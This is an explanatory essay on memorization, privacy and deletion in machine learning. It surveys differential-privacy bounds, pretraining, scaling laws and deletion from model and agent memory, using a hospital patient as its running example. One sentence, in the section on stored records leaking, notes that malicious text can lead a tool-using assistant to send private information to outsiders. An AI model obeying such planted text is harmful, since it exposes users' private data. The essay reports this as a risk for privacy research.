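excess memorization = I(model; training data) − I(model; θ)

I is the information, in bits, that one thing provides about another, and θ stands for the cluster's true properties, which the model has to learn anyway.

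The proof starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A model's only source of information about a future case is its training data, so it cannot hold more information about the future case than about the training data. When the future case and the training data are only weakly related, a strong data processing inequality gives a tighter limit, with a factor ρ below 1:

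I(model; future case) ≤ ρ · I(model; training data)

An accurate model needs a minimum amount of information about future cases, roughly a third of a bit for an error rate of one third. The model must hold at least that minimum divided by ρ in information about its training data. If ρ is 1/10,000, each bit about a future case requires 10,000 bits about the training data. A second inequality of the same kind limits how much of this information can be about θ, and the rest is excess memorization.

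In the Gaussian task, the cluster is a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions whose centre lies slightly away from the centre of the background. The excess memorization is at least on the order of d/n bits for n examples. Less memorization is needed as n grows because the learner can average the examples, which cancels some of the noise. The average is more closely related to future cases than any single example, so the model can keep fewer of the average's coordinates. Feldman and colleagues give a simple averaging method that comes within a logarithmic factor of the bound when n is below roughly √d.

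Memorization falls much faster in the sparse Boolean task, a yes/no version of the cluster task above, where the rate is d/2^(2n). If two examples differ at a position, that position cannot be fixed. Each further example therefore eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant positions and roughly doubles the share of fixed positions among those left. The number of positions needed for a reliable comparison is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so each further example reduces it by a factor of about four.

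With d = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give these totals:

| Task | Rate | 1 example | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian clusters | d/n | 10,000 bits | 100 bits |
| Sparse Boolean | d/2^(2n) | 2,500 bits | practically 0 |

In the Gaussian task, the average falls from 10,000 bits per example to 1. In the sparse Boolean task, the proof covers only values of n up to a small multiple of log d, which excludes 100 examples. The conclusion still holds, because a random position would agree across all 100 examples with a probability of only 2⁻⁹⁹, so the learner could identify the fixed positions and discard everything else.

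A dataset with few singletons (clusters with only one example) can still require a lot of memorization. Suppose it has 1,000 equally common Gaussian clusters and 7,000 examples. Only about six clusters would be singletons, so a theorem that covers only singletons would apply to almost none of the data. Feldman and colleagues show that clusters with more examples also require memorization. At d = 10,000, a typical cluster with seven examples would account for about 1,400 bits of memorized information, or 200 per example.

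All these figures depend on how similar two cases from the same cluster are. Feldman and colleagues chose a similarity so low that a single example is barely enough to learn from. At d = 10,000, the correlation between matching coordinates of two cases is about 0.01. If the correlation were 0.1, the bound for one example would fall from about 10,000 bits to about 90.

They argue that real data is like their tasks, because a model can do well on rare examples only by using many weak correlations. This seems plausible for photographs, where no single pixel identifies a bird, but less so for a drug reaction with two clear blood markers. Neither their paper nor the one by Brown and colleagues measures such correlations in real data.

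### From private averages to large AI models

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) make the much broader argument that no large model trained on varied user data can be both highly accurate and private. They rely partly on the theory above, which they cite to support the view that accuracy requires memorization, and partly on an argument about averages.

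Training repeatedly averages gradients that come from different users' data, so private training seems to require private averages. Suppose each of N users contributes a vector of d numbers, one per model parameter, and no vector is longer than Δ. For any differentially private estimate of the average, there is some set of vectors for which the mean squared error is at least on the order of

d · Δ² / N²

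This leaves out a factor for the privacy budget and some logarithmic terms. The error grows with the dimension d because the estimate has to hide a user's contribution in every coordinate. It grows with Δ because users who differ greatly from the rest are harder to hide. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that people complete phrases such as "my name is" differently, so their data pull a language model in different directions. They concede that if all users' data were alike, removing one user would barely change the result, and private training would be feasible.

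They expect Δ to grow like √d, which would make the bound d²/N². They conclude that an accurate private model needs far more users than parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need more users than there are people.

This conclusion depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. With a trillion parameters and a billion users, d²/N² is a million, so the estimate is off by a distance of about 1,000. But one user's vector can have a length of √d, which is a million, so the error is 0.1% of that length. In relative terms, the bound requires N to be well above √d, which means many millions of users instead of trillions. The bound alone therefore does not make the task impossible, although the error could still be much larger than the average if the users' vectors mostly cancel out, and training has to repeat the estimate many times.

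The step from averages to neural networks has its own weaknesses. El-Mhamdi and colleagues support it with a simple learning problem in which the loss is the squared distance between the parameters and each user's vector. The best parameters are exactly the average of those vectors, so an algorithm that could solve every learning problem privately and accurately could also estimate every average that way. No such universal algorithm therefore exists, but private training may still work for a particular network. A network needs accurate predictions, and many different parameter values can produce nearly the same ones.

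The bound also concerns the worst possible set of vectors, whereas the gradients of a real network may vary mainly in a few directions. Ordinary training doesn't need exact averages either, since it works with small random batches. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write only that secure training "seems at least as hard" as secure mean estimation, and the formal equivalence they cite is for resistance to malicious data, not for privacy. The lower bounds are a good reason to expect private training to reduce accuracy more when models are larger and users differ more, but they don't establish how much accuracy a particular hospital's model would lose.

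El-Mhamdi and colleagues want a moratorium that would stop companies and public bodies from selling large AI models or using them at scale. It would also cover any high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied user data. They also want regulators to presume that large models violate data-protection law until the developers show otherwise. Doubt about what a model has stored is reason enough to ask its developer for evidence, so this second demand does not depend on an impossibility theorem. The moratorium is harder to defend if privacy is merely difficult, since some developers might achieve it.

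Their paper also identifies a problem that differential privacy does not solve even when it works as intended. Information about one person often appears in other people's data. If the woman's susceptibility is hereditary, her brother's record may reveal it however well the hospital protects hers.

### Information that an attacker cannot extract

An attacker may be unable to recover a text even when a model has memorized it. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove this for a language model built for the purpose. They measure memorization with a score like Feldman's, applied to how well the model predicts a text, rather than in bits. Their attacker knows how a document begins, can send the model any number of prompts, and then submits a list of guesses for the secret ending.

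At each step of the secret, their model gives equal probability to the true word and k − 1 random decoys. With a vocabulary of 16 words and k = 4, the true word has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/16, so the memorization score is about 0.19. A 20-word secret leaves 4²⁰ candidates, about a trillion, and nothing in the model distinguishes the true one. An attacker who could read every parameter would learn 40 of the secret's 80 bits and still have almost no chance of guessing all of it.

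Che and colleagues also trained Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, on data with this structure, in which each secret had 256 possible endings. A list of 16 guesses contained the secret in 1 of 16 trials, the rate expected by chance.

But this protection fails if the model gives the true word even slightly more probability than the decoys at every step, because an attacker can then recover the secret by always choosing the most probable word. Che and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a pattern without data designed for it. The construction also doesn't protect records in the next-symbol task, where the right output is usually the next bit of the stored record, so an attacker could read out much of a singleton by asking for one bit after another.

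A model can compromise a person's privacy even if nobody can extract the secret from it. In the Pythia experiment, a simple test of how well the model predicted a text perfectly distinguished the planted secrets from unseen text. Somebody who already had a copy of the woman's record might use such a test to confirm that she was a patient at the hospital. Conversely, a text may be extractable even if its memorization score is low.

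A second result in the paper is more useful to the hospital. If δ is negligible, differential privacy limits an attacker's chance of extracting a secret to e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model. At ε = 8, this factor is about 3,000. That guarantee is weak enough to allow the woman's memorization score of 0.85, but an attacker with one guess would still have at most about 3 chances in a billion of extracting a random 12-digit insurance number from her record. So a model can, in principle, memorize the warning and still protect a detail that is hard to guess.

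Details that are easy to guess get no such protection. If the woman lives in one of 50 equally likely districts, an attacker without the model already has a 2% chance of naming the right one. Multiplying that by 3,000 gives a limit above 100%, which rules out nothing. The same is true of any yes/no entry that is about as likely as not, and of a rarer one, such as a psychiatric diagnosis that 1 in 100 patients has.

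## The case that more data and public pretraining reduce the conflict

How rare a case is depends on the dataset and on the representation, meaning the features a model uses to compare cases. The woman's reaction appears once in her hospital's 100,000 records but would appear about 100 times in a national database of 10 million. Her record may be unlike any other when a model compares all 200 entries, but similar to many others if the model has a feature for how quickly a person breaks down drugs.

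Developers can therefore try to reduce the conflict by collecting more records or by starting from a model that has already learned good features from public data.

### Why the number of similar records matters

Suppose the hospital joins 99 others and trains on all 10 million records, with the same DP-SGD settings as before. Each record can still push the model by at most 100 in total, against noise of 400. But about 100 patients now have the reaction, and if their gradients point the same way, their combined push can reach 10,000, which is 25 times the noise. The privacy budget changes little because it depends mainly on the share of records in each batch, not the total number of records.

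Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give an approximation that makes this general:

ε ≈ B√T / (σN)

B is the batch size, T the number of steps, σ the noise scale and N the number of records. With a cap of 1, k similar records can together shift the model by at most kTB/N, while the noise builds up to σ√T. The ratio of shift to noise is kB√T/(σN), or roughly kε.

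So a private model's ability to learn a rare case depends on the number of similar records multiplied by the privacy budget, not on their share of the data. This approximation omits a constant (about 5 for the hospital's settings), but it explains why the noise hides a single record at ε = 1 while a few dozen similar ones can stand out.

More records also make the model less dependent on each one, as in the d/n rate for Gaussian clusters. For that task, Feldman and colleagues conclude that more data is the only way to reduce memorization without losing accuracy. But this assumes a fixed representation, and they note that clusters in real data depend strongly on the representation.

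### What better features can replace

If pretraining alone raised the woman's chance of a warning from 10% to 60%, her record could raise it further to about 85% at ε = 1, compared with 27% when starting from 10%. The same privacy guarantee sacrifices much less accuracy when other data already support the right answer.

Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, compared the two remedies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and airplanes. At ε = 3, a neural network trained on raw pixels reached at most 59% accuracy, while a linear classifier reached 67% using the output of fixed, untrained image filters.

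The linear classifier did better because it learned faster, not because it was smaller. It had about as many parameters as one of the networks tested. DP-SGD has to take small steps so that the noise averages out, and the privacy budget limits how many steps it can take. Good features help because they let a model improve a lot in a few small steps.

Tramèr and Boneh then gave the raw-pixel network up to 500,000 additional images. The network needed about ten times the original amount of private data to beat the fixed filters. Features learned from public photographs did better still, reaching 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2, compared with 95% for the same features without privacy protection.

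Larger experiments showed the same pattern. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports results for private models trained on ImageNet at ε = 8. The best model trained from scratch classified 32.4% of the test images correctly. Pretraining on 4 billion labelled public web images and then fine-tuning (training further) privately on ImageNet raised accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 88.5% when the same network was fine-tuned without privacy. Even at the stricter ε = 0.5, private fine-tuning reached 83.8%.

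These results also weaken the argument by El-Mhamdi and colleagues that privacy gets harder as models grow. In the later experiments by Berrada and colleagues, a pretrained network with 947 million parameters reached 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, while one with 255 million reached 87%. The larger network's better features more than offset the noise in its additional parameters.

### Do the benchmarks measure private learning?

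Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, doubt that such results show much about sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also exists in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet can recognize cats before private training begins. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned web images, gets 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without using any of CIFAR-10's training images. It can do this with perfect privacy (ε = 0) only because the knowledge treated as private was already public.

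They describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represent sensitive tasks well, so private training needs to add little. In "Privacyland", sensitive tasks have little in common with anything on the web, so public pretraining may barely help.

Medical images are a better test. Berrada and colleagues pretrained a network on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it privately on 224,000 chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. The private model scored 89.2% at ε = 8, and the same model trained without privacy scored 90.0%. The gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were no larger in private models than in ordinary ones.

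This is the strongest evidence for the optimistic view, but Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini point out that it lacks a private model trained from scratch, so nobody can tell how much the pretraining contributed. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, made that comparison with other networks, on the same X-ray collection and on photographs of the retina that show damage from diabetes:

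| Images | Privacy budget | Best AUC without public data | AUC after pretraining on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | ε = 1 | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Chest X-rays | ε = 8 | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Retinas | ε = 1 | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| Retinas | ε = 8 | 67.4% | 80.8% |

Pretraining helped much more with retinal images than with X-rays, and more at ε = 8 than at ε = 1, which gives patients meaningful protection. The best published result on retinal images for a model trained without privacy protection is 95.1%, far above the result of any private model in the table. Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images.

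Neither study isolates rare cases. A demographic group in the X-ray data usually contains many patients, so a model could be equally accurate across these groups and still fail on every singleton.

### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended them to private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, and varied the noise over 18 levels.

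Their central quantity is the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, which is the noise left in the average gradient. For the hospital with 100,000 records it is 4/1,000, or 0.004. Larger batches reduce this ratio, but they have to compete for computation with everything else:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × batch size × text length × steps

For the same amount of computation, private training should use much larger batches and a much smaller model than ordinary training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best ordinary one.

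Extra computation eventually stops helping. Rearranging the approximation from Berrada and colleagues shows why:

σ/B ≈ √T / (εN)

Once batches are large enough for this formula to apply, making them larger no longer reduces the noise in the average gradient. Reducing it further requires data from more people, a weaker privacy guarantee or fewer training steps. Ordinary scaling laws have no such limit. McKenna and colleagues found that training on data from 100 million people at ε = 1 reaches it at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters.

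Closing the gap therefore requires data from more people as well as more computing power. McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a model with a billion parameters could take data from a billion people, even with a loose privacy guarantee (ε of about 10). They cite an estimate that a model with 20 billion parameters, trained without privacy protection, would need only about 2 billion examples.

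Google used these laws to plan VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model that it trained privately from the start. Its training batches contained about 518,000 text sequences, and its noise-batch ratio was about 0.000001. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the predicted final error was within 1% of the true value, but the model performs only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

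The scaling laws predict average error, which depends mostly on common patterns. The signal from a group of k similar records grows with kε, where ε is the privacy parameter, so a larger private dataset first improves performance on cases that were already fairly common. The signal from a record unlike any other stays below the noise no matter how large the dataset becomes.

### The privacy of the pretraining data

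Public pretraining protects the hospital's patients partly by relying on other people's data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object that "publicly accessible" does not mean "not sensitive". GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could complete a man's telephone number because he had put it in a technical report. Its training data also included a long chat log whose participants probably did not know it was public. If a company fine-tunes such a model with ε = 0.1, the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and the model may still output the telephone number.

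The same problem can arise with rare medical facts. If a pretrained model gives the right warning because it memorized a published case report, the hospital no longer needs the woman's record, but the model may reveal details about the patient in the report. That patient may have agreed to publication in a medical journal without expecting a chatbot to repeat those details.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini suggest pretraining on carefully selected sources, or on data whose owners have consented to this use. But much of the benefit of pretraining currently comes from huge uncurated collections, and they leave open whether curated data would work as well. The case for public pretraining is therefore strongest for general medical knowledge that appears in many textbooks, because a model can learn it without memorizing any one patient's data.

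VaultGemma's developers applied differential privacy (DP) to all of its training data, so they didn't have to separate public data from private. When they prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorized continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. But the DP guarantee (ε ≤ 2) covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not everything about one person.

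### Do models forget examples on their own?

Later updates may erase the traces of a record that a model trained on early in a long run. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) tested this by planting unusual examples in the training data, removing them and continuing to train. The researchers then measured how well an attacker could detect or guess the planted examples.

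In a speech-recognition model, planted phrases became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 further training steps. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than phrases the model had never seen. Image and language models also forgot training examples. This suggests that pretraining on huge datasets, where a model may see each example only once, gives some privacy without added noise.

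Forgetting gives the least protection to difficult examples, which matter most here. Jagielski and colleagues found that models forget difficult examples more slowly than easy ones, and repeated examples more slowly than those seen once. They also constructed a clustering problem in which a single outlier permanently changes the result, however much data the algorithm sees afterwards. Training on more data therefore tends to cause forgetting but does not guarantee it.

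It may also harm accuracy on rare cases. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted how often image models got a training example right and later got it wrong. The models never forgot 31% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the images they did forget tended to have unusual features. Wei and colleagues add that an atypical example can remain easier to detect than a typical one even after the model stops getting it right. The woman could then be worst off, because the model would have lost the warning but still contain evidence of her presence.

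### New rare cases in larger datasets

A larger dataset turns some singletons into groups, but it also brings in cases that were missing before. Feldman's Zipf example shows how much depends on whether the number of possible items grows too:

| Training examples | Possible items | Singletons | Share of examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 8,500 | 17% |
| 500,000 | 50,000 | 11,900 | 2.4% |
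| 500,000 | 500,000 | 77,000 | 15% |

If the list of possible items is fixed, ten times as much data cuts the share of singletons (items that appear only once) to a seventh of what it was, so accuracy depends far less on memorizing them. But the number of singletons still rises, so a model that fits every one would memorize more people's records. If the added data comes from new hospitals that bring new conditions in proportion to the data, the share of singletons hardly falls.

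Some groups can never become large. A condition that affects one person in a billion has about eight patients in the world, too few to stand out from the noise at ε = 1 even if every hospital shared its records. A severe reaction to a newly approved drug may have no earlier cases. Engineers can simulate some emergencies, such as an animal running onto a road, but not a drug reaction whose cause nobody knows.

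## The case for storing rare information where it can be deleted

Some cases stay unique however much data a hospital collects, and if nothing else predicts the right answer for them, the information has to be stored somewhere. Feldman's theorem doesn't require storing it in a model's weights, the parameters in which training mixes information from everyone's data. The theorem also covers nearest-neighbour models, which keep their examples in a list. A hospital could therefore accept that it needs the woman's record and still keep it out of the weights.

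The separate store can be a database that the system searches, a table of facts that the model was trained to consult, or extra parameters that the system loads only for certain topics.

### Searching a database at the time of use

The most common design, retrieval-augmented generation, does not change the language model. A smaller model converts every record into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a new patient arrives, the system also converts the patient's details into a vector, finds the stored records with the most similar vectors, and gives the language model the text of those records followed by the question. To delete the woman's record, the hospital removes its text and its vector.

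Deleting a record from the database works only if the model was not also trained on it, because training could leave a second copy in the weights. Ordinary language models hold many facts in their weights, so it can be hard to tell whether an answer came from the database or from training.

### Training a model to look facts up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the facts out of the weights from the start. They call these systems limited memory language models in later versions of the paper.

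The researchers first had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model trained on these examples then marked the facts in the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The marked facts formed a database of 54.6 million entries of the form (entity, relation) → value, such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio.

Wherever a fact appeared, the training text now contained a database query followed by the value it returns. The model learned to predict the next token as usual, except that the training loss excluded errors on returned values. It was therefore trained to write a query for Napoleon's birthplace but not to memorize the answer, "Ajaccio". When the model is used, it writes a query, a program finds the closest database entry and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

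The 382-million-parameter model scored 31.9% on a test of factual precision in biographies. An ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text scored 14.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 34.0%. The model's score fell to 12.8% when the researchers disconnected its database.

In a second test, the model had to fill in the missing word in a short factual statement. Disconnecting the database lowered its score only from 58.1% to 38.5%. Guessing probably explains part of the remaining score, because an answer counts as correct if the right word is among the model's first five guesses, and a person's occupation is often easy to guess. But Zhao and colleagues concede that some facts stay in the weights.

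They then tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. They removed the database entries for 5% of the data. In a statistical test, the resulting model was indistinguishable from one that had never had those entries, and it did as well as before on everything else. A leading method that deletes information by changing the weights made the model worse at other tasks. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a later design of the same kind, also passed this test.

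The approach suits facts that fit into one entry. A rule linking two blood markers to a dangerous reaction might fit, but a patient's full history would not. Any fact that the marking model fails to mark still trains the weights as usual.

### Giving rare knowledge its own parameters

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2026) kept rare knowledge in parameters that were separate from the rest of the model. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by topic, split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536 clusters. A cluster can have its own block of parameters.

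For each document or question, the system finds the closest cluster at every level and adds those clusters' blocks to a small "anchor" model, which makes the model about 10% larger. Training updates only the loaded blocks and, in some versions, the anchor. A block for a narrow topic rarely changes, and only when the system trains on similar texts, so training on other subjects does not overwrite the rare facts in it.

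Memory blocks greatly improved recall of rare facts. The researchers asked models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements and grouped the elements by how often they appear in the training data. On the rarest fifth, a 1.4-billion-parameter model answered correctly 17% of the time without memory blocks and 83% of the time with them.

One experiment tested whether the knowledge was in the blocks by preventing a 410-million-parameter model from loading the one-sixteenth of its memory that best matched the question. Accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. Most of the knowledge was therefore in the matching blocks, as intended, though the anchor or other blocks still supplied some answers.

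But a sixteenth of the memory is a lot to delete. If the clusters are about equal in size, it corresponds to 200 million documents. The main experiments used three levels of blocks, so even the smallest block would cover about 780,000 documents. A hospital that wanted to remove one patient's data would have to discard or retrain a block that also holds knowledge from many others. Pouransari and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and say that privacy was not the focus of their work.

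The same mixing makes the blocks efficient. The memory for the 1.4-billion-parameter model takes up 42 gigabytes, while a searchable copy of the training documents takes up 70 terabytes. The blocks also helped more on tests of specific knowledge. They raised the average score from 46.9% to 52.4%, while searching Wikipedia raised it to 49.2% and searching the training documents lowered it slightly. But a developer who compresses many records into shared parameters can't cleanly delete one of them.

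*Memorization Sinks* (2025) divides a network more finely. Each training sequence activates the shared neurons plus a set of memorization neurons assigned to that sequence. These assigned neurons are active less often, so other sequences disturb them less, and details specific to the sequence accumulate there. The paper derives a nonzero upper limit on how much memorization ends up in the shared neurons.

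The memorization neurons are meant to be switched off after training, to protect privacy and improve generalization. For the hospital, that would discard every rare case at once, including those of patients who never asked for deletion.

### An audit of deletion from a fact database

A test like TOFU gives one overall result, so it cannot show why a model still answers a question about a deleted fact. The fact may survive in the weights, or another entry may lead to the same answer. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated these explanations by putting each question to the 382-million-parameter model under three conditions:

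- The fact is in the database and the search is on, which gives the normal accuracy.
- The fact is gone but the search is on, so a right answer may come from another entry.
- The fact is gone and the search is off, so a right answer must come from the weights or a guess.

Each deletion also removed entries that stated the same fact under other names. The audit covered 12,228 combinations of deleted fact and question wording. With the search off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of them. With the search on, the result depended on what else was in the database:

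| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, search on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original 54.6 million entries | 46% | 0.7% |
| One entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% |
| The same facts under other names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Added entries that are similar but have different answers | 46% | 7.2% |
| Added entries that lead to the same answer | 33% | 13.6% |

In one example from the last group, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States. The model still answered "Washington, D.C." because the search found an entry for the seat of the US government.

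The 13.6% is an average over three subjects, and it understates how badly deletion can fail. In the countries database of this kind, the model still answered 46% of direct questions correctly after deletion, compared with about 63% before. In the politicians database, it scored about zero even before deletion, so there was nothing to recover.

The 0.11% is encouraging, but it measures only correct answers, and Che and colleagues showed that a model can hold information that nobody manages to extract. The audit also covered only one small model.

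If deleted information can still be recovered from another entry, whether that is a failure depends on where the entry came from. If a second patient's record independently shows that the antibiotic is dangerous, the hospital may keep using that record. If the other entry is a summary of the woman's own record, the deletion is incomplete.

### Deleting from the memory of AI agents

Copies and summaries are a much bigger problem in AI agents that carry out tasks over many sessions and save notes about their users. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested whether these agents delete what a user asks them to.

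Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems, plus language models given the whole conversation. They wrote 135 deletion requests into 50 long conversations and made a second version of each without the requests. A system earned credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the version without a request. It also had to resist attempts to extract the fact, keep unrelated memories and still learn similar new facts.

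No system passed more than two of the 135 deletion requests (1.5%). The standard is strict, since one wrong answer fails a request, but the individual scores were also poor. Most of the systems had no way to act on a request, which was the usual reason for failure. A basic retrieval system, for example, stored the deletion request as another memory. LangMem, one system that could delete, removed far too much with one of the language models, and only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts still counted as preserved.

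In most of these failures, the system never tried to delete the information, and better software could fix that. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies what remains after a system does delete. It places 456 secrets in long conversations. For each secret, one message states it directly, and about eight others reveal it only in combination. One secret is that a company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. Separate messages about the contract, the firm's owner and the owner's marriage together reveal it.

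The researchers deleted the message that stated the secret, then let a language model choose ten more to delete from twenty that a search had found. Given all the remaining evidence, a language model could still work out 39–76% of the secrets. Ten deletions should have been more than enough, since three well-chosen ones prevent a typical secret from being inferred and five are always sufficient. The main obstacle was the search, which found only about half of the relevant messages because many did not resemble the deletion request.

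Checking the deletions by asking the assistant would have given false reassurance. In the simplest system, which stores individual messages, the assistant could answer only 8–11% of the questions through its own search after these deletions, but the stored messages still revealed 41–46% of the secrets. Zhang and colleagues designed the secrets to leave such trails, so the figures do not measure how common the problem is in real conversations. It is likely to arise in medical records, though. A changed prescription, an intensive-care bill and a referral to an allergy clinic might still reveal the woman's reaction even if the hospital deleted the entry about it.

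Some copies of deleted information are easier to remove because the system itself created them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot about living in Paris and later deletes that message, but the chatbot's earlier replies still reveal the location. The proposed remedy, DeLLM, keeps a graph of which messages the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. Deleting a message also deletes every reply that depended on it, directly or through other replies.

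In one test, an ordinary assistant with memory still answered at least 96% of questions about facts that users had asked it to forget. With DeLLM the figure was 2.5%, and accuracy on the remaining facts stayed at 100%. Deleting messages by similarity alone removed as much as DeLLM did only when it deleted so many messages that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to about 26%.

The graph is useful only if each reply depends on few messages, so DeLLM shows the model at most five earlier ones. If the model saw the previous exchange every time it replied, as is common in chatbots, deleting one message would delete everything after it. The graph also misses links between things the user wrote, so a remark about running beside the Seine would remain after the user deleted "I live in Paris".

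Summaries and user profiles need the same treatment. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in a profile may stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone. It treats whether such dependencies can be traced reliably as an open question.

### Can a stored record leak?

A record in a database is, until someone deletes it, more exposed in one respect than a record in the weights. The database holds all 200 of the woman's entries word for word, and a search can add them to the context of a model that may repeat them. Ohrimenko adds that if an assistant can use outside tools, malicious text may cause it to send private information to a third party.

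With a database, the hospital can restrict who searches the records and log which ones each answer used, which it can't do with ordinary weights. A doctor can also remove mentions of the fracture and the district from the record before storing it.

No such measure provides differential privacy, because that guarantee applies to the output of the whole system. For her record to raise the next patient's chance of a warning from 0.10 to 0.70, the privacy budget must be at least 1.9 (with a negligible δ), wherever the hospital keeps the record.

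### Will the search find the right record?

A search for similar records may miss the relevant one. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that the immediate input is often a poor query. Someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs a log from an earlier session, but vector search finds the text most similar to the question and cannot identify causal links.

In the hospital's example, a new patient with the woman's susceptibility would match her on only about six more of the 200 entries than an unrelated patient would on average. About 20,000 of the 100,000 stored records would therefore, by chance, look more similar to the new patient than hers does. Searching only by the relevant blood markers would solve this, but somebody has to know which markers those are.

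Even facts with a clear name can be hard to retrieve. In the audit by Raeesi and Roed, the model using the original database scored about 82% when it had to continue a sentence about a fact, but 25% when the question followed two worked examples, although the database contained the same facts. The Apple test also made retrieval easier, because a question about an element's atomic number names the element. A patient in an emergency may have symptoms that do not point to the relevant record.

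Du warns that each round of summarizing drops rare details, even important ones, and gives the example of a missed allergy record, which could be fatal. Keeping the original records avoids this loss but leaves more private information in the store.

A failed search does not necessarily make the model perform worse than it would with no store. Pouransari and colleagues found that a model loaded with the wrong memory blocks was at least as accurate overall as the model without memory. But after a failed search, the next patient's chance of a warning would fall back to 10%.

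### What deletion still costs

A separate store makes the woman's information easier to find and delete, but the next patient still loses the warning that depended on it.

Under Ohrimenko's strict definition, if the hospital deletes the record, it must also delete any general rule about the two blood markers that a model derived from it. Ohrimenko suggests that a system could rebuild a summary from its remaining sources after a deletion. If 20 other patients had the same reaction, the rebuilt rule would probably be unchanged, but if the woman was the only one, the system would have nothing to rebuild it from.

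Before anyone asks for a deletion, the hospital could use the same graph to list the warnings that depend on a single patient. Doctors could then look for more cases while they still have the first one.

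## The case that safe conduct in rare emergencies does not depend on remembered examples

If the hospital deletes the woman's record and no other patient had her reaction, the next patient with her susceptibility is in the same position as someone whose condition the hospital has never recorded. Patients with unrecorded conditions arrive even if nobody asks for a deletion, and memorization cannot help them because there is no record to memorize. Treating them safely requires another method, which might also protect the patients who would have benefited from the woman's record.

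### Emergencies that are missing from the data

A dataset contains evidence of how much it is missing. If somebody picks one of the hospital's records at random, the chance that it is unlike all the others equals the share of singletons. The chance that the next patient is unlike any on record should be almost the same. This is the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate, which Turing developed with his assistant I. J. Good.

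If p is the frequency of one kind of case and the sums run over all kinds, the two quantities for n records are

expected share of singletons = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

expected chance that the next case is new = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

Matching terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, and the sums differ by less than 1/n, or 0.001 percentage points for 100,000 records. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) likewise reports that the estimate's bias falls as 1/n.

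The true chance also varies little from one dataset to another. According to a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the probability that it exceeds its average by t or more is at most e^(−t²n), where n is the number of records. With 50,000 records and t = 0.02, the bound is about 2 in a billion.

In Feldman's Zipf example, that chance was about 17%. By the same reasoning, if 85 of the 50,000 records are dangerous singletons, as supposed earlier, about 0.17% of future cases will be dangerous and of a kind nobody has recorded. Memorizing all 85 would help with about 0.08% of future cases, provided these conditions are as common as those behind other singletons.

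Forgetting one singleton adds about 0.001 percentage points to the 17%. If the hospital has a fallback that works for unrecorded conditions, and it works equally well for the woman's condition, honouring her request reduces safety very little. The argument depends on that second assumption, because a fallback may handle some kinds of danger well and others not at all.

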